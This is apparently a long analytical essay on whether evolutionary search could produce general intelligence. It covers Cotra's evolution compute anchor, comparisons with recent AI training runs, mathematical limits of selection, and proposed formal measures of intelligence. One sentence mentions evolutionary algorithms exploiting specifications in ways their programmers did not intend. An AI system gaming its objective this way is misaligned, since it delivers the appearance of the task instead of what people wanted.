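The first two rows make the environment look negligible, but they cover only a single world on a single machine. Cotra's estimate involves 10^21 worms. If they all share one world, and simulating it takes as much computation as simulating their brains, that allows 20 billion FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Two million nematodes share each square metre, so this leaves 10,000 FLOP/s to simulate the surroundings of each. If every worm needed its own Minecraft-sized world, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The environment could therefore need a trivial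 amount of computation or far more than everything else combined, depending on how much detail intelligence needs in order to evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the least detailed world that would be enough, and gave up.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulated world needs to be realistic. They think an artificial setting designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast instincts and sharp eyesight. They also think a candidate could probably be tested well in far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime. If so, even Cotra's figure for the brains' computation is too high.

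The estimate of 10^60 is the least useful of the set. Ahuja and Schmidt note that one FLOP per atom per second is almost certainly far too little for a real molecular simulation, and that Meandering Moose does not explain the factor of a million. The calculation also assumes a population of ten billion people for the whole billion years. It does show how sharply the required computation rises if the simulation must be physically accurate, which Shulman and Bostrom also concede.

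Erdil's energy estimate is better grounded. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature. Physicists call this Landauer's principle. Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the Sun and radiates them back into space. At the temperature of space, 3 degrees above absolute zero, that energy would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then makes four deductions:

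- two or three orders of magnitude because a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five because real systems run well above the theoretical minimum
- two or three because most of the energy contributes nothing to evolution
- two because the Earth's surface is about 100 times hotter than space.

That leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36, or 10^45 over a billion years.

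Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or body, because the average joule of sunlight surely does less computing than a joule in a brain. Their upper bounds are just below Cotra's figure, but the method they describe gives a much higher number. A brain that runs on 20 watts and does 10^15 FLOP/s does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of Earth's energy would support about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. To reach 6 × 10^40, they would have to discard nearly all of the energy or assume a much less capable brain, and the answer would then depend mostly on that choice. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as an unpolished draft, and it is not a good reason to lower Cotra's estimate. They also acknowledge that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so Earth's energy budget is not an upper bound on what a rerun of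 evolution would require.

Erdil's other revision allows for the observation selection effect. He uses an estimate, from one of Hanson's models, that a civilisation able to spread through space arises on about one planet in 10^20. A programmer could make up for those odds much more effectively by running one planet for longer than by simulating 10^20 planets. In the hard-steps model, a run *k* times as long is about *k*^*n* times as likely to complete *n* hard steps. The run would therefore have to be about 2,000 times as long with six steps, or about 5 million times as long with three, which is roughly the range Erdil allows.

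He also gives a reason to make no adjustment. The abilities that matter for general intelligence seem to have evolved within the last 10 million years, while hard steps should be about 300 million years apart on average, so the last hard step probably came before those abilities evolved. But some gaps could be much shorter, and the timing evidence doesn't rule out one recent hard step.

### A forecast built on the anchor

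Cotra gave the evolution anchor, one of six in her forecast, a weight of 10 percent. She put 80 percent on anchors that require less computation and the remaining 10 percent on the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. These percentages are about training AI with the methods of 2020, mainly gradient descent, and are not the odds that evolutionary search would work. Cotra regards the anchor as a soft upper limit because she thinks researchers with that much computation would probably find some way to succeed.

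She also chose not to lower the anchor to reflect her view that engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly straightforward ways. One reason was that she might have underestimated evolution's computation elsewhere. For the smallest animals, for example, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) writes that he thinks Cotra's central date for transformative AI, around 2050, is no longer plausible. He attributes the error mainly to the estimated growth in "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as well as better hardware and more spending. The estimate was 3.6-fold a year, both in Cotra's forecast and in a later version of her model, but the actual growth was 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency tripled each year instead of rising by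 about 30 percent, as the forecasts had assumed.

By Alexander's account, the anchors hardly affected the result. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a forecast based only on the most plausible one, a brain-sized model trained on tasks that take hours to days, gives almost the same date. (Alexander prints the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10^41.)

Critics of the review reply that this is a poor defence. Nematodes account for more than 90 percent of the evolution anchor, and their nervous activity has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. The critics argue that if a method can produce such a meaningless number, its more reasonable-looking numbers should be doubted too. They also dispute Alexander's view that no paradigm change has upset the forecast. Much recent progress came from letting models compute for longer while they answer a question, which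 Cotra's model did not include. Alexander considers that development relevant but too small to count as a new paradigm.

The argument over dates is mostly irrelevant to evolutionary search, because the companies whose progress contradicted the forecast were not rerunning evolution. The complaint about nematodes is more relevant, because it concerns how much of evolution's computation was necessary.

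### What a rerun could leave out

The critics are right that most nematodes, including all those alive today, were never ancestors of humans. But selection works by discarding candidates, so any evolutionary search has to evaluate many that leave no descendants. It does not have to evaluate 10^21 at a time, because that number reflects how many nematodes the environment could feed. Cotra thinks natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

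Counting only the human branch gives a much smaller total. Suppose 10 million individuals were alive at any time, Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit for the population before farming, and each had a modern human brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s. Over the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, they would have done about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the evolution anchor. That period includes the step from clever animals to humans, which a programmer cannot skip. But the calculation starts from an ape's brain, which a programmer using selection alone would have to evolve first.

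Shulman and Bostrom and Cotra identify several other kinds of waste that an engineer could reduce:

- Lethal mutations keep recurring. A program could record which changes always kill and stop trying them.
- Many mutations have similar effects, but natural selection has to test each one separately. A program could use the results of one test to predict others.
- Luck often decides which animals survive. An artificial test could measure the desired behaviour more cleanly, so that fewer good candidates die by accident.
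- Populations get stuck at local optima. A programmer could notice this and make the search explore more widely, or set a series of gradually harder tests.

Gradually harder tests require a score for intelligence, as does any attempt to select only for intelligence, and such a score may not exist. The other ways to reduce computation would help with any score.

Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" and that they have no good basis for choosing. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's anchor to 10^36 FLOP, and saving 25 would reduce it to 10^16, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes. The second figure is hard to believe, because researchers have run evolutionary algorithms for decades with far more computation than that, and none has produced general intelligence. If savings that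 large are possible, they require techniques nobody has found.

The total computation evolution used is therefore weak evidence that evolutionary search needs resources on the same scale. At best, that amount was sufficient once, and a smaller amount might also be enough. A computer given 10^41 FLOP might still fail, since the figure leaves out the environment and any luck that Earth may have had.

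### The comparison with today's AI

In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It estimates that training this language model, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers often don't publish these figures, so newer models may have used more. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second of evolution, Grok 4's training corresponds to about 50 seconds of evolution.

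Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The next table shows how long that growth would have to continue before one training run matched the anchor, for each of the savings that Shulman and Bostrom consider possible.

| Saving | Computation needed | Compared with Grok 4 | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
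| None | 10^41 FLOP | 200 trillion times as much | 20 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 FLOP | 2 billion times as much | 13 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 FLOP | 20,000 times as much | 6 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 FLOP | One 50-billionth as much | 0 |

Twenty years of such growth is very unlikely. Cotra expected falling hardware prices to contribute about six orders of magnitude before levelling off, according to Epoch AI's summary of her model. The full anchor is 14 orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4's computation, so the other eight would have to come from spending. That would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to $10 quadrillion, many times the world's annual output. Without large reductions in the computation needed, a rerun of evolution is out of reach for the foreseeable future, as the doubters say. If the computation could be cut by ten orders of magnitude, a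 rerun would need only 20,000 times as much as Grok 4, which might become affordable.

Current AI systems show that useful abilities can take much less computation than evolution used. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft at a high level with about 10^23 FLOP, which is as much computation as evolution used in a hundredth of a second. Cotra argues that if AlphaStar's training had been only as efficient as natural selection, it should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same point about GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023, whose training used as much computation as about two seconds of evolution by Cotra's count. Anyone who claims that AI in general needs as much computation as evolution used therefore has to explain why these systems are so much more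 capable than worms.

This evidence doesn't refute the narrower claim about selection alone, because none of these systems relied on selection alone. Language models learn by gradient descent, which gets far more information from each trial than selection does. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, would cut the weight of the evolution anchor to 3 percent because he considers evolutionary algorithms so much less efficient than gradient descent. Language models also learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. The roughly 10^26 FLOP used to train a model do not include the computation evolution used to produce those brains.

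A better biological comparison for such a model may be one person's education. Cotra estimates that a human brain does about 10^24 FLOP by age 32, so Grok 4's training used about 500 human lifetimes of computation. A child starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning, and grows up among people who already know a great deal. Similarly, a language model starts with a learning method that engineers designed, and learns from text that people wrote. An evolutionary search that starts from random networks has neither advantage, so the computation used to train a language model is a poor guide to how much that search would need.

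## What mathematics says about the limits of selection

The amount of computation nature used does not settle how much a search for intelligence needs. Computer scientists and biologists have also studied the question by defining simplified versions of selection and proving how their running time grows with the size of the problem.

Most of their results turn on the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. For a problem with 100 parts, a search that takes *n*^2 steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30. Theorists usually treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as hopeless, but the line is rough. *Monotonicity of fitness landscapes and mutation rate control* takes an algorithm whose running time grows as the square of the genome's length and applies it to real DNA. For the 3 billion letters of the human genome, at 20 minutes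 a generation, that would mean about 340 trillion years. (The algorithm tests one child at a time, and natural populations test many at once.)

### What selection can learn from a score

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. In his model an organism faces *n* conditions, each true or false, such as whether a certain protein is present. For every combination *x* of conditions there is a best response, *f*(*x*), which is +1 for "act" and −1 for "don't". The organism's genome encodes its actual response, *r*(*x*). If the combination *x* occurs with frequency *D*(*x*), the organism's performance is

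Perf = Σ *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*),

which is the share of right responses minus the share of wrong ones. A perfect organism scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.

In each generation, the process produces a limited number of mutants and tests each on a sample of experiences. It keeps one that does detectably better than its parent or, if none does, one that does about as well. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process can get within any chosen error *ε* of perfect performance, for every target in the class and from any starting point. The population, the number of generations and the number of experiences may grow only polynomially in *n* and 1/*ε*.

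Rules of the form "act if all of these conditions are true" are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common. For example, the best rule might be to act when A, B and C are all true.

| Organism's rule | Right | Wrong | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 1/8 | 7/8 | −0.75 |
| Act if A | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0.25 |
| Act if A and B | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| Act if A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

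Each correct addition raises the score by an amount that a reasonable number of tests can detect. Valiant proves that mutations which add, remove or swap one condition are enough, and that the number of generations grows only slightly faster than *n*. The number of experiences he allows for each test grows much faster, as (*n*/*ε*)^6, which is 10^18 for 100 conditions and an *ε* of 0.1. He proves that this many are enough, but fewer may also work.

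Valiant shows that parity functions are not evolvable, whatever the mutations or the encoding of the rules. Under a parity rule, an organism should act if an odd number of the conditions in some hidden subset are true. If the subset is A and B, an organism that acts whenever A is true will be right in two of the four cases and wrong in the other two, so its performance is zero. The same holds for every parity rule based on the wrong subset, however close that subset is to the right one. With 100 conditions there are about 10^30 parity rules, and all but one score zero.

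Other methods learn parity easily. Each experience and its correct answer give one equation about the hidden subset, and a little over 100 experiences are usually enough to solve for it. Selection cannot do this because it uses only the total score, and that score doesn't show which experiences the organism got wrong.

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman later showed that, under this restriction, a class of functions is evolvable if and only if it is learnable from "correlational statistical queries", as described in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020). Such a learner can only propose guesses and find out, to limited precision, how well each one correlates with the right answer.

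Much then depends on an organism's experiences. Linear threshold functions, for example, describe a simple artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. According to *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009), these functions are evolvable for a fixed distribution of experiences but not for all distributions. The form of the score matters too. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) derives a large new family of evolution algorithms for organisms that give graded responses and lose more for larger errors.

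We can't tell from these results whether intelligence is evolvable, because nobody knows what class of functions it belongs to. The theorems also cover only a single stage of evolution with a fixed target. Valiant thinks life evolved through a long series of stages, with the functions that evolved in one stage serving as inputs to the next. Such a series can build circuits of any complexity, as long as each layer is useful on its own.

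Evolution also doesn't have to produce every skill directly. People can solve a parity problem by counting, although selection for parity would not have found the answer in a reasonable time. Their ancestors only had to evolve brains that could learn to count.

### Climbs that never reach the top

The usual worry about evolutionary search is that it will stop at a local optimum, but on some landscapes it would take too long to reach even that. Take strings of three bits and score them from 0 to 7 in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each string differs from the next by one bit. A search that starts at 000 and always takes the smallest available improvement will visit all eight strings, although the best one, 100, is only one bit away from 000. The same construction with 100 bits gives a climb of about 10^30 steps, which would take a computer making a billion steps a second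 about 40 trillion years.

A search that took the largest improvement would jump from 000 to 100 at once, but some landscapes have no such shortcuts. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) studied a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of *K* other genes. Even when *K* is only 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. Most computer scientists accept, though nobody has proved, that some problems of finding a local optimum have no polynomial-time solution. Kaznatcheev showed that if this is true, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak quickly on all these landscapes, even if it sometimes accepts a worse candidate.

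Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, distinguishes such "hard" landscapes from the "easy" ones of traditional theory, and finds hard ones even among landscapes with a single peak. Later work examines how complex the interactions between genes must be for climbs to be long. Kaznatcheev (2024), in *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth*, recounts that every climb is short if each gene has two possible states and a diagram linking each pair of interacting genes has no loops. Slightly more complex diagrams allow exponentially long climbs. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes diagrams that are still close to a simple chain but on which no climb is short.

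Hard landscapes are a bigger obstacle to finding the best design than to finding a good one, and intelligence doesn't have to be at a peak. On a hard landscape, the population keeps finding improvements for as long as the search runs, so Kaznatcheev argues that computational complexity makes open-ended evolution possible on a finite landscape. But the improvements may be too small or come too slowly to produce anything useful. His proofs show only that hard landscapes exist, and he considers it an open empirical question how common they are in nature.

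### Crossing flat ground

Both kinds of climb depend on a slope in fitness. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, ask how long a population needs to discover a function it lacks entirely. In their basic model, every DNA sequence within a certain distance of a target has the function, and all other sequences are equally fit. Until the population reaches the edge of the target region, selection can't help and the sequence drifts at random.

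Suppose the target is 1,000 letters long and a sequence works even if half its letters are wrong. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence has about three quarters of them wrong, and only about one random sequence in 10^64 works. Drift also pushes sequences away from the target. When half the letters are right, a random mutation is equally likely to hit a right letter or a wrong one. It always spoils a right letter but corrects a wrong one only a third of the time, so a step away is three times as likely as a step closer. Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began. If there had always been as many bacteria and similar cells as there are today, about 10^30, and each had tried a new sequence every generation, they would have tried about 10^44 sequences in total.

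Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the expected time for evolution to reach a target region grows exponentially with the sequence's length, unless the region is wide enough to include typical random sequences. Running a polynomial number of independent searches does not change this if they start far from the target. Recombination speeds up discovery by at most a factor proportional to the length, so the time remains exponential. Even a very large number of randomly scattered targets may not be enough to avoid exponential time.

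They propose that evolution escapes through a "regeneration process". Genomes often make spare copies of genes, and a copy may be only a few mutations away from doing a job similar to the original's. If the copy needs three particular changes in 1,000 letters, the chance that its first three mutations are the right ones is one in 4.5 billion. Most copies will accumulate other mutations and never succeed. But the genome keeps producing new copies from the same starting point, and the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence. The process requires both a starting point near the target and repeated attempts from it.

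An evolutionary search is on flat ground when every candidate gets the same score, as with the bacteria bred for their IQ scores, which all get zero. The theorem confirms that a larger population would not make that experiment work. It has much less bearing on a search that builds on parts that already work, and evolution had brains to modify for hundreds of millions of years before it produced human ones.

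### How much information selection gathers

Another approach is to calculate how fast selection can add information to a genome. The physicist David MacKay (2003) did this in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* for a population in which each individual's fitness is the number of correct bits in its genome, as in the example of counting ones. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives.

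Without recombination, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. Intuitively, each survivor was one of two candidates, and a choice between two options supplies one bit. With recombination, the gain can be about the square root of the genome's size in bits. If genomes have 100 million bits, about half of them correct, the number of correct bits varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 5,000, half the square root of 100 million. The half of the population with more correct bits averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting that half gains about 4,000 bits.

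Without recombination, the first round of selection would gain just as much, but the descendants of a few good genomes would soon take over, and only new mutations would then supply variation. Recombination keeps reshuffling the correct bits, so one genome can inherit bits selected in many different ancestors, and the population can gain thousands of bits again in the next generation.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit, which holds for any form of selection, mutation and recombination. They measure information by how far selection has moved the population from the state it would be in under mutation and chance alone. The information gained per generation cannot exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies or falls short of its maximum. They also found that maintaining information takes less selection when it is spread thinly over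 many genes than when selection fixes one gene precisely.

Human evolution fits comfortably within these limits. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (Raj, 2012) cites estimates of 200 to 800 million bits of useful information in the human genome. Even at one bit per generation and one generation a year, selection would have supplied 600 million bits in the 600 million years since the first neurons. In MacKay's model, selection with recombination could fill a 100-million-bit genome in a few tens of thousands of generations.

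But a limit on speed doesn't predict how fast a search will go. In MacKay's model, every correct bit helps regardless of the others. Raj's own estimate shows how much depends on that. He supposes that a capable learner requires *C* correct bits and that each improvement requires changing *R* bits together, so the search has to try 2^*R* combinations each time. If the cost of testing a candidate is *κ* per bit, the total cost is

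½ × 2^*R* × *κ* × *C*^2 / *R*.

With 400 million bits, jumps of 30 bits, a billion candidates alive at once and 25 years to test a finished candidate, the search would take 170 million years. With jumps of 40 bits, it would take about 130 billion years. Raj chose 30 bits so that one generation could test every combination. His result is therefore an illustration, and no one has measured the real size of the jumps.

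### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seem to rule out any general-purpose search. Averaged over every possible landscape, all search algorithms perform equally well, provided that none tests the same candidate twice. For example, if four candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible landscapes. After a program tests any three candidates, two landscapes remain possible, and the fourth candidate scores 1 in one and 0 in the other. The earlier scores therefore don't help predict the next one, and no rule for choosing the order of tests does better on average than another. Averaged over all landscapes, an algorithm that breeds from the best candidates does no better than one that breeds from the worst.

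The average gives equal weight to every landscape, and almost all of them are noise in which a candidate's score doesn't help predict its neighbours' scores. Describing a typical landscape for strings of 100 bits requires listing about 10^30 separate scores. The physical world is much more regular. An animal with slightly longer legs than its parents usually runs about as well as they did, so a search that stays close to successful candidates has an advantage.

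The theorems apply equally to gradient descent and every other search method, so they give no reason to think selection is worse than other methods. They do show that a search succeeds only if its assumptions fit the problem, and the choice of mutations is one of those assumptions. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* describes a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in which the evolving organisms are computer programs. Reaching the target takes exponential time if mutations are uniformly random. When simple programs generate the mutations, orderly changes are more likely, and the time grows only slightly faster than the square of the problem's size. No computer can calculate Chaitin's ideal distribution of mutations exactly, so a real search would have to approximate it.

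### Three claims of impossibility

Some researchers have drawn much stronger conclusions. Ideal reasoning is intractable, meaning that the computation it requires grows too fast for any brain as problems get larger. According to several theories, people instead use shortcuts that evolution has fitted to their environment. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Patricia Rich, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2020) formalise the task of finding suitable shortcuts and prove that it is intractable too. These theories therefore avoid an intractable problem for the brain only by assuming that evolution has solved another one.

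This is a good objection to anyone who says "evolution found it" to explain why finding it was feasible. But evolution could still find good shortcuts. Intractability means that no method solves every case quickly, including the worst cases a mathematician can construct. Evolution faced one particular series of environments, and its solutions only had to be better than the competition.

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that general AI is impossible within the current algorithmic approach. Their argument rests on "affordances", the opportunities or obstacles that things present to an agent with a goal. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a paint tin or wedge a door. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, so Roli and colleagues infer that no algorithm can handle them and conclude that only organisms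 can exploit new affordances.

The premise about lists is plausible, but the inference from it is weak. An algorithm can find something that nobody has listed. A short program can test whether any number is prime, though no list of primes is complete. Yampolskiy notes that the literature on evolutionary algorithms is full of surprising solutions that satisfy the programmer's specification as written but not what the programmer intended. In those cases the search exploited an opportunity that the programmer had not foreseen. Roli and colleagues could answer that such programs still operate within rules that somebody wrote. But DNA also has a fixed alphabet, and what a sequence can do depends on its environment. A simulated world may well offer too few opportunities, which is a reason to build a richer one.

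Yampolskiy's case against evolving software rests mainly on the lack of results and the computation required, but he also cites a mathematical bound by Rylander, Soule and Foster. The bound uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. An evolutionary algorithm that gets its random numbers from a formula is itself a fixed program, so its output cannot be more complex than the program. Rylander and colleagues conclude that larger populations or longer runs must eventually stop producing new solutions.

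That conclusion is wrong as stated. A one-line program can print 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and every number is new. The bound limits the length of the description of the whole run, which consists of the program and how long it ran. A run with a short description can still contain a very good solution somewhere. Algorithms that use physical randomness or outside data also take in information that the original program did not contain.

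His other explanation, that working programs are scattered with no gradual path between them, is more serious. But it applies to source code, where one wrong character can stop a program from running. Slightly changing one weight in a neural network usually changes its behaviour slightly. Yampolskiy says that evolving neural networks remains "a strong possibility" for creating general AI, so he does not claim that evolutionary search as a whole must fail.

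### Proofs that would also rule out humans

Any proof of what selection cannot do must be consistent with the fact that natural selection produced general intelligence. Yampolskiy applies this check to some of the explanations he considers. For instance, writing a fitness function for complex software is very hard, but he points out that biological evolution succeeded under the same constraint. He also accepts that if complex software cannot be reached gradually, and if animals are solutions to problems in the same sense as programs, then the standard account of the origin of species is also wrong.

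An argument against evolutionary search can be consistent with human evolution if it identifies something that nature had and computers lack. Roli and colleagues do this by claiming that organisms are not algorithms. But they need separate evidence that cells do something no computer could simulate, and the impossibility of listing all of a screwdriver's uses is not evidence of that. The more ordinary differences, such as nature's enormous populations and ready-made physical world, are matters of quantity. They may make rerunning evolution on a computer impractical, but not impossible in principle.

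A proof that selection almost always fails can also pass the check if humans evolved by luck, because observers exist only where selection happened to produce them (the observation selection effect). Valiant designed his theory to exclude luck by asking which mechanisms can evolve without any unlikely event. The timing of human evolution also limits how much luck can explain, since Earth's history leaves room for only a handful of very improbable steps. A theorem would therefore pass if it required a single exponentially unlikely accident between apes and humans, but not if it required one for every improvement to the brain.

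## Whether general intelligence can be written as a fitness function

The theorems about selection take the fitness function as given. A programmer who wants to evolve general intelligence has to write one, and the doubters' second claim is that nobody can. A useful fitness function would have to give high scores only to generally intelligent systems. It would also have to reward small improvements in candidates that are still far from intelligent, because otherwise selection could not favor those improvements.

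### A formula for intelligence

The best-known attempt at a formal measure is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who surveyed some 70 informal definitions and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned this sentence into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
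- *μ* is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and that pays out no more than 1 in total.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ(*π*), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

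The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its program. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

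Two of their small games show how the formula works. In the alternating game, the agent moves up or down, and in round *k* it earns 2^−*k* if it moves in the opposite direction from the round before. In the slide game, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which earns 2^(−*k*−4), or climb, which earns nothing. After a climb, it slides down in the next round and earns 2^−*k*. If these were the only environments, and their shortest programs were 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer), their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32.

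| Agent's behaviour | Reward, alternating game | Reward, slide game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates, and always climbs | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.073 |
| Alternates, and always rests | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.064 |
| Never alternates, and always climbs | 0 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| Acts at random | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.038 |

The best agent's score is 1/8 × 0.50 + 1/32 × 0.33. The agent that always rests gives up four fifths of the reward available on the slide, but it scores only about 12 percent less than the best agent because the slide game has the longer program and so a smaller weight. The climber that never alternates does worse than chance. For similar reasons, Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one fairly complex environment but fails in the simplest ones.

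No program can calculate the full score. The sum has infinitely many terms, and finding *K* for even one environment means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs never finish running, and no general method can identify all of them.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced the infinite sum with a random sample. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Long programs turn up less often in such a sample, so the sampling supplies the weights without calculating *K*. They discarded programs that ran for too long, tested each agent in the remaining environments for up to 100,000 rounds, and averaged the rewards.

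In the longest runs, six agents ranked as expected. An agent that acted at random scored zero. MC-AIXI scored highest. It approximates AIXI, the ideal agent that would maximise Legg and Hutter's formula. MC-AIXI did less well in short runs because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn.

A programmer could use this test as a fitness function, but testing large candidates would take a lot of compute. Most of the agents played 10,000 sampled environments for 100,000 rounds each, or a billion rounds in total. If a candidate needed 10^15 FLOP per round, about what a human brain does in a second, one test would take 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's figure for a human brain up to age 32. Testing a million such candidates would take 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as training Grok 4. Early candidates would be far smaller and take far less compute to test.

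It is also unclear whether a high score would indicate anything like human intelligence. Legg and Veness could not understand many of the environments whose programs were 30 symbols long. They also describe a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple algorithm that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments in that test had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. But a test on which people and such a simple algorithm score alike is a poor guide for a search meant to produce human-like intelligence.

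### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and so does every weight in the formula. Theorists call this language the reference machine. Suppose another language needed 3 bits for the slide game and 5 for the alternating game. The agent that always rests would then score 0.023 and the climber that never alternates would score 0.042, which reverses their order in the first language.

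Legg and Hutter point out that switching programming languages lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages. They expect this number to be small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves the weight, so a ten-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the score can depend on the reference machine. It constructs a machine that puts almost all the weight on a single environment, which permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from a chosen rule of behaviour. With a suitable choice of machine, any rule that a computer can follow, even "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The same method can bring AIXI's score near zero. For example, a machine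 rigged to add ten bits to every ordinary program frees enough weight for one hostile environment to push AIXI below 0.001 while other agents score above 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

They consider these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Veness varied some details of their own machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape, and the ranking of the agents hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only one basic language.

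The weighting has other critics. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the entire score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

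These objections weaken the claim that the measure is universal more than they weaken the case for using the formula in a search. A programmer only needs a measure of intelligence that puts enough weight on the problems she cares about, and she can choose the reference machine accordingly. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, every search has to assume something about its problems. Here the programmer makes that assumption when she chooses the reference machine, and she can't settle that choice by mathematics alone.

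### Efficiency instead of performance

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, and he rejects the idea of measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how hard it is to generalise from that practice to the test. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Without these controls, a developer could reach any level of skill by adding built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

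Chollet wants to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people. His test should therefore assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with. For example, people expect objects to persist when out of sight and other agents to pursue goals, and they have a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry. The test should not rely on anything learned, such as language.

The two measures have more in common than this disagreement suggests. Like Chollet, Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the ability to learn quickly, and they note that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually solve a problem without much intelligence. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. *On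 the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) goes further than Chollet and considers learning efficiency as a universal definition.

Using Chollet's measure as a fitness function has a complication that doesn't arise when someone tests a finished system, because evolution itself builds knowledge into the candidates. Chollet observes that natural selection can write only a little information into DNA, and only about features of the world that stay the same for long enough. If a program used the same kind of puzzle for ten thousand generations, the puzzle would become one of those stable features. Candidates would then seem to learn efficiently because they had inherited knowledge of how to solve it. To prevent this, the programmer would have to keep changing the tasks or limit how much information a genome can hold.

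### Giving IQ tests to bacteria

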